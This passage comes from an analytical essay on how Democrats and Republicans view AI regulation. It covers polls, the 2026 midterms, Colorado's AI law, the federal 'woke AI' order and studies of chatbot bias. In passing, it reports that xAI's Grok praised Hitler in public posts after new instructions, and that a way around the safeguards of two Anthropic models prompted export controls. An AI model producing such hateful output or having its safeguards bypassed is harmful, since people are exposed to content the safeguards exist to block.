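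Between those dates Al Gore, a Democratic vice president and presidential candidate, had become the best-known advocate of action on climate change. Oil and coal companies had reason to support politicians who opposed limits on emissions, most of whom were Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), argue that Republican voters were largely reacting against messages from Democratic politicians, which were common in news coverage. If they are right, a party can turn the other party's voters against a cause just by promoting it loudly.

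Genetically modified food never became a party issue, although many Americans distrusted it and companies with a great deal of money at stake defended it. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats thought genetically modified food was worse for people's health than other food. When Vermont required labels, food companies asked Congress for a single national rule. In 2016, Congress overrode Vermont's law with a weaker standard that let companies use a scannable code instead of words. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, with members of both parties on each side.

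AI resembles climate change in several ways. The proposed remedy for both is often federal regulation of business, which the parties disputed long before either issue arose. Experts warn about future harms that ordinary people cannot check, so voters must decide whom to believe. Foreign competition gives opponents of regulation a patriotic argument, as it did in 1997, when the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The unanimous vote shows that such an argument need not divide the parties, though it can still defeat a law.

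AI, like genetically modified food, makes people in both parties uneasy for several reasons, including suspicion of large companies and a feeling that the technology is unnatural. In both cases, states acted first and industry then asked Washington to preempt their laws with a single lenient standard. But farm states elect politicians of both parties, and no president or presidential nominee built a campaign around modified crops, so voters had few party cues to follow. On AI, by contrast, Trump had taken the industry's side against state laws by December 2025, and Democratic candidates had already campaigned against AI over electricity bills.

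## What voters in each party say about AI

By the autumn of 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted more regulation of it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to hold both views.

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Overall, 8 percent thought development was too slow, and about a quarter were content with the pace.

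### How wide is the gap?

Party gaps have been somewhat smaller on questions about regulation. In October, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support was 74 percent among Democrats and 61 percent among Republicans, a gap of 13 points. Independents were the least supportive, at 56 percent. On an ordinary left-right issue they would fall between the two parties, so left-right views probably don't explain their lower support. Many independents pay little attention to politics, and some may have had no opinion.

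In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation of AI, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

Some questions hardly divided the parties. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, Democrats chose safety over innovation as their priority for AI by 80 percent to 10, and Republicans did so by 73 percent to 18. Early in the year, the Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026) published a survey of 1,800 voters in which 70 percent of each party worried about AI's effect on manufacturing jobs.

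| Poll, 2026 | View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | +22 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to October 5 | Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80 | 61 | +19 |
| Navigator Research, October | AI needs more regulation | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Navigator Research, October | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46 | 34 | +12 |
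| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80 | 73 | +7 |
| Alliance for American Manufacturing, early 2026 | Concerned that AI could hurt manufacturing jobs | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A small gap between the parties in a single poll may be due to chance in sampling. If two in five respondents belong to each party, the margin of error for the gap is about 2.2 times the margin for the whole sample. AP-NORC's overall margin was 2.9 points, so its 22-point gap could be off by about 6.5 points in either direction and would still be large. *Trump and AI* had an overall margin of 4 points, which makes the margin for the gap about 9 points, so the 7-point difference on safety may not reflect a real difference between the parties.

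The parties are further apart on climate change than on any AI question in the table. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. That 55-point gap is two and a half times the largest in the table. Majorities of the two parties also took opposite sides on climate change, which they did not do on the AI questions.

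### How the gap has changed since 2021

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but that gap has closed. In November 2021, Pew found that 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. When Pew repeated the question in June 2025, the figures were 50 percent for Republicans and 51 percent for Democrats.

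The forum writer who concluded in 2023 that fear of AI was more common on the right was therefore correct at the time, but the pattern soon disappeared. In October 2026, Navigator asked whether people were more anxious than hopeful and found a gap of plus 12 points. Navigator and Pew worded their questions differently, so the three figures don't form a single series. Still, they fit the other evidence, including the daily polls on support for AI development, that the parties switched positions around the time Trump returned to office.

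The parties have switched positions on how they feel about AI, but their views on regulation have barely changed. In 2023, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating it or not far enough. About three-quarters of Democrats and six in ten Republicans chose "not far enough", a gap of roughly 15 points. Three years later, the gaps in the Navigator and Reuters/Ipsos polls were 13 and 19 points. Views on regulation have perhaps been steadier because Republicans who are fairly relaxed about AI can still distrust the companies that make it, and those who are worried about it can still dislike federal agencies.

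Overall public support for regulation was already high and has grown slowly. More than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy in a May 2025 survey that Sanders and Schneier cite. In Navigator's polls, the share wanting more regulation exceeded the share wanting less by 48 points in December 2025 and by 54 in October 2026. Rasmussen Reports found that 64 percent of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI in September, up from 61 percent in March, though that 3-point change is within the poll's margin of error.

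Americans' general opinion of AI also worsened during the year. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. Only 11 percent thought the effect was positive.

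### What each party wants the government to do

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that protecting American workers should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. About half said so of promoting innovation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three.

The parties differed on other goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article on the same poll, reported that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. The parties disagreed on these subjects before AI became a political issue. A bill to limit how much electricity data centres use, or one that exempts companies from rules to beat China,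 would raise those older disagreements, much as the bills in Colorado and Illinois raised disagreements about race and the regulation of business.

The journalist Clara Ence Morse said in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that neither party had developed a line on AI as each has on abortion or immigration, and that being liberal or conservative did not reliably predict a person's stance. But she said that Republican candidates tended to talk about national security and winning a race with China, while Democrats were more negative about AI in general and more likely to mention it on their campaign websites.

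Worry about jobs is one of the most common complaints about AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to 商傳媒. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74 percent), large corporations (73 percent) or illegal immigration (60 percent).

The poll suggests that people well beyond the young, urban office workers in Leicht's forecast think they or their neighbours are likely to lose out. One of them, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

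People who agree that AI should be regulated may still disagree about who should regulate it, a question that had divided state legislators by party. Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust with the job. Nearly half chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, and a third chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. Independent experts cannot enforce rules unless a government gives them the power, so the most popular choice leaves open the question that divides the parties.

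### Whom voters trust on AI

When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. This near tie seems to contradict both the New York Times/Siena poll of the same month, in which Republicans led, and the Rasmussen poll, in which Democrats led.

Much of the conflict between polls comes from the answers that pollsters allow. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, and 39 percent did. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally. So more than half of the sample had no preference, and the 2-point difference between the parties among the rest is well within the margin of error.

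In the April Fox News poll, 97 percent of people picked a party, compared with 44 percent in the AP-NORC poll. Among those who picked one, the split was almost the same, with 53 percent choosing the Democrats in the Fox poll (51 of the 97 percent) and 52 percent in the AP-NORC poll (23 of the 44 percent). When a pollster presses people who have no real preference, they seem to split roughly evenly, and small differences in sampling or wording can then put either party ahead.

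Rasmussen's result is harder to reconcile with the others. The firm surveyed likely voters, who favoured Democrats on many subjects in the autumn of 2026. Around the same time, it published a midterm forecast with Democrats 8 points ahead and another poll in which they led on national security, where voters have usually preferred Republicans. Some of the Democrats' lead on AI therefore probably reflected their broader lead. In the Times/Siena poll, by contrast, Republicans led on AI even though they did badly in the rest of the poll. These polls give little reason to think that voters consistently prefer either party on AI.

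Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither party. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't think Democrats would do a better job.

In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved. *Trump and AI* let people answer that they were not sure, and 29 percent did. It also breaks down its results by party.

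| | All likely voters (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Disapprove | 52 | 86 | 18 | 50 |
| Not sure | 29 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 37 | 4 | 77 | 32 |

Approval of Trump's AI policy was 36 points lower among Democrats than Republicans, while approval of his performance as president was 73 points lower. Only 4 percent of Democrats approved of each, so the gap was smaller on AI entirely because fewer Republicans approved. Few Republicans disapproved of his AI policy, but more were unsure than approved. At the time of the poll, Trump had spent most of a year fighting state AI laws.

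Many Republicans may not know what the administration's AI policy is. Asked what Trump cared about most, 42 percent said innovation, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent were unsure, although 73 percent of Republicans put safety first themselves. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. In Zaller's model, Republicans who learn that their president opposes most regulation might adopt his view, or they might keep their own and think less of his record. The polls can't yet show which will happen, because so many Republicans haven't heard his position.

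### Sex, age, education and use of AI

Americans also divide on AI along lines other than party, and on some questions those differences matter more. In Navigator Research's October survey, 45 percent of women were anxious about AI and 21 percent were hopeful, while men split almost evenly, with 34 percent anxious and 35 percent hopeful. The 11-point difference in anxiety between women and men is nearly as large as the 12-point difference between Democrats and Republicans.

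Women vote Democratic more often than men do, but that explains little of why women are more anxious about AI. Among Democrats, 46 percent are anxious, compared with 34 percent of Republicans. If the Democratic share were 10 points higher among women than among men, and the Republican share 10 points lower, party would explain only about 1 point of the 11-point gap between women and men, and other factors would have to explain the rest.

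The gap between mothers and fathers is wider than the gap between women and men overall. Mothers were more anxious than hopeful, by 46 percent to 21, while fathers were more hopeful than anxious, by 37 percent to 29. College-educated women were the most anxious of the groups Navigator singled out by sex, at 51 percent. That result fits the view that AI threatens office work, although nothing in the survey links their anxiety to their jobs.

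Anxiety about AI varies much more with how often people use it than with party. Among people who rarely or never used AI, 58 percent were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 26 percent of frequent users. That 32-point difference is more than twice the partisan gap on the same question. It is unclear whether use affects anxiety or the reverse, since people who find AI useful may grow less afraid of it, while people who fear it may avoid it.

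Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally, so use does not explain why the parties differ. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, 26 percent of each party used AI regularly in early 2026, while 30 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans had never used it. Eight percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans trusted it a great deal. If use spread in only one party, it could open a gap unrelated to what leaders say.

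AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than people over 60, even though younger adults have been the quickest to adopt the technology. Young people have longer careers ahead of them, and Nathaniel Persily said at a Newsweek event after the election that even technically skilled Stanford students feared AI would displace them.

People who felt uneasy about their own finances or thought badly of the economy were more likely to be anxious about AI (49 percent) than people who felt confident about either (29 percent). Some of this gap may be partisan, because voters tend to think better of the economy when their own party holds the presidency.

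These divisions mostly disappear when people are asked about policy instead of their feelings. Sixty-two percent of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, only 4 points below the overall figure, and so did 57 percent of people who told Navigator that they loved the technology. If the industry wants voters to oppose regulation, getting more of them to use its products will probably not be enough.

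### Sponsors and question wording

Navigator Research, which provides polling and messaging advice to progressives, found 66 percent support for regulation. Rasmussen, whose results have often been more favorable to Republicans than other pollsters' have, found 64 percent. Rasmussen's question offered the conservative argument that the government should stay out of the way and let the free market decide, but only 26 percent chose it. Because the two pollsters have different leanings and asked different questions, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

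The manufacturing survey warrants more caution. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, a partnership between manufacturers and the steelworkers' union, asked voters whether they agreed with the statement "I'm concerned that AI could negatively impact manufacturing jobs." People tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, especially when they have no firm opinion. The statement also says only that AI "could" affect jobs, so people who think the harm unlikely can still agree. Both features raise agreement in each party, which leaves less room for a gap between them. The survey also found that 73 percent of voters wanted data centre projects to use American-made materials, a policy the alliance campaigns for.

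The results also change when people must choose between innovation and safety. When AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, about half of adults said promoting innovation was extremely or very important. In *Trump and AI*, where respondents had to pass over safety to choose innovation, only 12 percent chose it. People can value innovation and still rank it lower. It's also easier to choose "safety" than a particular safety law, because people can each imagine a rule they would like. A conservative parent may think of chatbots and children, and a union member may think of layoffs.

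The 61 percent of Republicans who want more regulation would not necessarily all support a particular bill. Fewer state legislators supported a specific law on risk assessments than supported early regulation in general, and voters' support might also drop once they hear what a law would require, what it would cost and who supports it.

### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

AI became a much higher priority for Americans before the midterm elections. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest rise of any issue that year. By then AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health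 care (41 percent). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who takes the risks of AI seriously, said before the election that AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be, according to 商傳媒.

This rise in AI's salience is an early test of the forecast that majorities of the two parties will come to disagree as salience grows. Salience tripled in ten months, and about six in ten Republicans still wanted more regulation at the end of that period. This is only a mild test, though, because four in five Americans still didn't include AI in their top five issues.

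Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on November 3, and journalists disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. Curi described the results as a rebuke to the technology industry and to billionaires (*What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, 2026). Chow argued that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes. He told a Newsweek panel that only 1 percent named it (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

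The exit polls appear to contradict Buchanan. AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite a poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Voters asked about major factors can name several issues, but Cygnal asked what had actually driven their vote. Even on the question about major factors, larger shares of voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than named AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, although their organisation campaigns for AI safety and would have had reason to claim a larger effect.

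CBS News also reported that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, and that this opposition benefited Democratic candidates. Opponents could favour Democrats even if data centres changed nobody's vote. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 52 always vote Democratic and 48 always vote Republican. If 80 percent of the Democrats and 60 percent of the Republicans oppose data centres, about 42 opponents vote Democratic and 29 vote Republican, a split of 59 percent to 41. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data centre in their area and still voted for Republican candidates.

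The economy better explains the national result. CBS News (2026) found that voters who thought the economy was bad, had suffered from inflation or had seen their finances worsen over two years voted for Democrats. If Cygnal's 1 percent is right, AI could have changed the margin in a typical race by about a point at most, and only if people who would otherwise have split evenly all voted the same way. That could decide a very close race but not control of both houses.

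Cygnal's figure could still understate AI's importance, because AI overlaps with issues that rank higher. Someone who blames data centres for their electricity bill may tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said on the Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any single thing AI was doing. That feeling may influence votes even if a poll doesn't record it as concern about AI.

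The election could also affect AI policy even if AI did not decide votes. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, which Gardner (2026) wrote with Jennifer Huddleston for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses AI's role in voters' decisions separately from what the results mean for existing policy debates. Legislators often respond to what they think voters care about, and they had just watched local measures against data centres succeed in areas that lean towards either party. Buchanan's poll gave them another reason to pay attention. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

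## Disputes over bias, censorship and "woke AI"

Democrats and Republicans both complain about biased AI, but they usually mean different things. Many Democrats worry about software that treats people worse because of their race or sex when it screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Many Republicans worry about chatbots that give progressive answers to political questions or refuse to express conservative views. Adam Thierer had predicted this pattern and thought it had arrived around the time of the 2024 election. "AI has entered the culture wars," he said in R Street Institute's *Perspectives on US Tech Policy After November*, adding that each party feared the technology would violate its values.

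### Why one side's remedy is the other side's bias

The two complaints mostly concern different software, so a legislature could in principle address both. They conflict because some people see the usual remedy for discrimination as a form of bias.

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 100 men and 100 women. The software has no data on their sex, and it passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women, so women pass at 60 percent of the men's rate. Federal employment agencies have traditionally treated anything below 80 percent as a sign of "disparate impact", which means that a rule puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The employer then discovers that the software marks people down for gaps in their work history, and has that factor removed. Now 50 men and 42 women pass, which brings the women's rate to 84 percent of the men's.

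Supporters of discrimination rules would say the employer removed a bias, because a gap in someone's work history may reveal little about how well they would do the job. Critics would say the employer introduced a bias by altering an accurate prediction to get a preferred mix of men and women. Who is right depends on whether the gaps predict performance, which varies by job. The parties were arguing about disparate impact long before chatbots existed, and in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority.

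### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of a protected characteristic. The law covered systems used in decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care and housing. Operators of ordinary chatbots only had to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

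The lead sponsors were all Democrats, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but the votes did not follow party lines exactly. The House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate approved the final version 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democrats held 46 of the 65 House seats and 23 of the 35 Senate seats, so at least three House Democrats voted against the bill and at least five Republican senators voted for it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed weakening the act.

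Colorado legislators postponed the main duties in the state's AI law from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block them. It argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). It also argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive.

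Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described this as the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said that such laws required companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion.

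Colorado's attorney general then said he would not enforce the act that summer while a replacement was on its way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Polis signed the replacement on May 14. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been a little ahead of his time.

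| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and businesses using the system must take reasonable care | None |
| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Required of businesses using the system | Not required |
| Technical documentation from developers | Required | Required |
| Notice to people affected | Required | Required, with a plain explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
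| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Yes, if technically feasible | People may request "meaningful" review |
| Start of main duties | June 30, 2026, after a delay | January 1, 2027 |

The new act drops the phrase "algorithmic discrimination". Older discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI, and the act sets out how courts should divide fault between a system's developer and the business that used it. The replacement act passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). At least 11 of the 12 Republican senators voted for it. Republicans including Barbara Kirkmeyer and Cleave Simpson were among the sponsors of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

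Opposition to Colorado's bill nearly vanished once it no longer dealt with bias, as happened with Idaho's 2019 law on risk scores. This fits the theory that how a bill defines the problem can decide whether it divides the parties. But Republicans were choosing between a mild law and a stricter one due to take effect within weeks, so a vote for the replacement was also a vote for less regulation. Democrats were facing a federal lawsuit, and their own governor had wanted changes from the start. The near-unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that the parties had come to agree on how to regulate AI.

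### The federal order on "woke AI"

Vice President JD Vance raised the conservative complaint about bias and censorship at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and making AI good for workers. According to Roll Call's transcript (2025), he promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

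Trump turned the third priority into an executive order on July 23. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The White House order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to the large language models (the models behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Private customers can still buy any model, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

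Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can therefore meet part of the neutrality requirement through disclosure, for example by publishing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

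One of the order's examples of the problem is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. That description matches Google's Gemini. Google had admitted the error and paused Gemini's images of people in February 2024. OpenAI said in response to the order that it believed ChatGPT already complied.

The White House budget office then told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires them to ask each vendor for its acceptable use rules, a summary of how the model was built and tested, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of political bias tests and for any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules, which would include a state's. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency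 can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance sets no minimum score for models and exempts national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring called the guidance "relatively limited" in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, since it does not ban any particular model.

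The language became milder as officials wrote it into contracts. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, published a draft clause that named DEI as a dogma. The June draft kept the two principles but dropped the reference to DEI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

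The final version took effect on October 19. It leaves out the ban on partisan judgments and nearly all mention of "unbiased AI principles", and calls for "reasonable efforts" by vendors to make their models accurate and objective, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time.

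Within a year, Colorado's Democrats gave up the duty to prevent discrimination, and a Republican administration gave up much of its wording on neutrality. In both cases, companies that would have had to comply had objected.

### Do chatbots lean left?

Researchers have mostly found that chatbots lean left, but how far they lean depends heavily on the test. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) cites earlier work that placed models such as ChatGPT to the left of the general population.

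*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with politicians, and asked them to decide real Swiss ballot proposals. The models looked progressive on the questionnaire and centrist on the proposals. This may be because the broad values in a questionnaire are easy to agree with, while a ballot proposal comes with drawbacks and opposing arguments. Swiss parties differ from American ones, so the results cannot show where the models stand between Democrats and Republicans.

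In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans rate models' answers to political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought many of the answers leaned left, although Republicans saw a stronger lean. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The conservative complaint therefore has a real basis, and developers can address it without a new law.

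DiGiuseppe and Robison's persuasion experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), also found that, among people who received no warning about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. A short warning raised suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Democrats could come to distrust a chatbot just as quickly if their leaders told them it favored Republicans.

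Companies have responded to the complaint with their own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. A month later Anthropic published a test that gave models matching requests from the left and the right and compared the quality of the answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97. Each company chose its own definition of bias, and all of these models now have successors. Still, Anthropic had little reason to favor Grok, and the Claude and Grok scores were only 2 points apart even though the two companies have very different political reputations.

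People seem to care about bias in chatbots, but less than they care about accuracy. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, asking them to rate from 1 to 7 how important four features were when choosing an AI service.

| Feature | United States (average) | Germany (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 |
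| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated reducing bias almost as highly as safety. They cared much less about whether AI promotes positive values, which is closer to what conservatives mean by "woke". Democratic supporters in the United States and Green supporters in Germany rated all four features higher than other respondents did. The party difference on bias was larger in Germany, but the comparison is rough because the Greens are a small party, while Democratic supporters made up about half of the American sample.

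People who supported free speech also tended to support reducing bias, the opposite of what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected. They suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's output as speech that deserves protection. If so, voters may be less receptive to accusations of AI censorship than they were to similar ones against social media companies. But the survey came 16 months before Trump's order, and it asked what people wanted from a product, not what they wanted the law to require.

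### Have AI companies acquired party labels?

Anthropic has come closest to being treated as a Democratic company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of using fear to win regulation that would serve its interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company agreed with the administration on much of AI policy and that the subject should not be partisan.

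A larger dispute followed in early 2026. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Officials said they had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Amodei answered that he could not in good conscience agree.

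The administration labelled Anthropic a security risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", applying a term for progressive chatbots to a company that had set limits on military use. The dispute had nothing to do with Claude's answers to political questions. GSA's March draft contract clause also combined the two issues, requiring neutral models and permission for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft dropped the permission requirement.

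In June the administration placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both models. Masnick (2026), a technology writer critical of the decision, wrote that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now applauding Trump for doing it. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

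The same month, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a partnership to use Anthropic's AI in state government, as Chakraborty (2026) reported in *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*. Anthropic was in conflict with Trump, but Newsom had also worked to stop some of the stronger AI rules proposed in his state, so the partnership is better evidence of his relations with the company than of his party's views on regulation.

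On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour. *Trump administration throws toys out of the pram* (Pickard-Whitehead, 2026) quotes her ruling that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". A week later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic was back in favour with the administration, according to *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A company's party label can evidently change within months if that label depends on its relations with the president.

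Musk has deliberately given xAI a political identity. He promoted Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots he considered woke. In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised, blamed the new instructions and removed them. Democrats have criticised the company over such episodes, and the Justice Department took xAI's side in Colorado. But xAI is not simply a Republican company, since Musk fell out publicly with Trump weeks before the Hitler posts.

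Other companies gained their political associations mainly by seeking good relations with the president. Anthropic, by contrast, did not hire a "Trump whisperer", as Kahn (2026) put it in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*. The public seems to have noticed the other companies' ties to him, since the parties' views of OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta moved further apart between 2024 and 2026 in Axios' reputation poll. But partisans still used and trusted AI itself about equally.

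### Safety testing, jobs and children

The dispute over bias has had its widest effect on the debate over whether states may regulate AI at all. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump used Colorado's act as an example, arguing that it might force models to give false answers. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes companies alter truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. A complaint about discrimination rules thus became an argument for preemption, which would also affect laws unrelated to race or sex.

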